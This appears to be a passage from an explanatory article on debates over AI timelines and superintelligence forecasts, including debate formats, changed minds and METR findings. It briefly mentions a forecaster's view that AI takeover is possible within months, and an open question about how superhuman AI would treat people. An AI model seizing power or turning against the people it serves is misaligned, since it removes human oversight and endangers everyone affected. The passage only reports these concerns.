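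The same thing happened at LessOnline, where most of the audience presumably knew the norms. Shapira had copied the format of the web series *Surrounded*, in which challengers take turns against one speaker, with 15 minutes for each topic and an audience that could remove a challenger by raising flags. One challenger doubted that godlike AI would arrive within ten years and felt "less sure" about twenty. Shapira began to announce that they agreed it would *probably* arrive within twenty, and the challenger had to correct him. Speakers can guard against this by attaching a probability to a concession, such as "If that were true I'd change my mind, but I think the chance is about 1 percent." They can also write down what they agree on and approve the wording, as Narayanan and Kokotajlo did in 2025.

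### Arguments, events and changed minds

In November 2026 Patel published an unusually detailed account of changing his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributed the change to the debates he had been having and the progress he had been watching, and he called mathematics "a really important update".

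Patel described how fast this progress had been. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Two years earlier he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models with so much knowledge never connected ideas from different fields to discover something new. He had noticed a specific thing that AI couldn't do, so he knew what it meant when AI began to do it.

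The proofs changed his forecast only together with an argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at. He wrote that mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so they value a new theory more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies, by contrast, mostly want to improve their models, and a machine that tirelessly tries ideas from neighboring fields can find ways to do that.

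Many others changed their forecasts that month for a different reason. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2021 that takeoff would be gradual, now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

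Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that people were "updating too quickly". The report was about AI speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything. METR had not studied that step. Narayanan had pointed to it on Undark's podcast two years earlier.

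Evidence of this kind can push people further apart. Suppose two people both raise their credence that AI will soon automate AI research from 30 to 90 percent. If that happens, one sees an 80 percent chance of superintelligence and the other sees a 5 percent chance. Both rule it out otherwise. The first person's credence in superintelligence rises from 24 to 72 percent, and the second's rises from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. The gap between them has tripled, even though both responded correctly to the same evidence.

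In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called many of his readers' objections interesting and compelling. One reader doubted that Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because the reader had one and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that he himself had argued for a year and a half that models were less useful at work because they learned so poorly.

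Three days later Patel published the discussion in which he had called timelines a big crux. His guests were Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. *Noam Brown* (2026), an earlier episode of Patel's podcast, included a notice that they and two others were due to speak in October on a panel organized by the trading firm Jane Street, which had hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in 2011. Businesses and journalists outside the community now stage these arguments, but they often invite the same few people.

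Patel had expected a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than he thought they would. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They differed mainly over whether AI could keep finding much better ways to use computing power and data if AI companies had only a fixed amount of both. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability. Both thought even Erdil's figure was alarming enough that the world needed a serious plan.

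In their 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, Erdil's median was about 2063 and Kokotajlo's was 2027. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030 in the joint statement of 2025, but by November 2026 he was again predicting superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was by then 2040. The questions were not identical, but the gap seems to have shrunk from about 36 years to 13, almost entirely because Erdil moved. AI progress since 2023 is a more likely cause than their dialogue, which took three hours.

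They also disagreed about how AI would treat people once it far exceeded them in number and ability, and about whether it is reassuring that today's models mostly seem nice. AI's successes in mathematics do little to answer that question.
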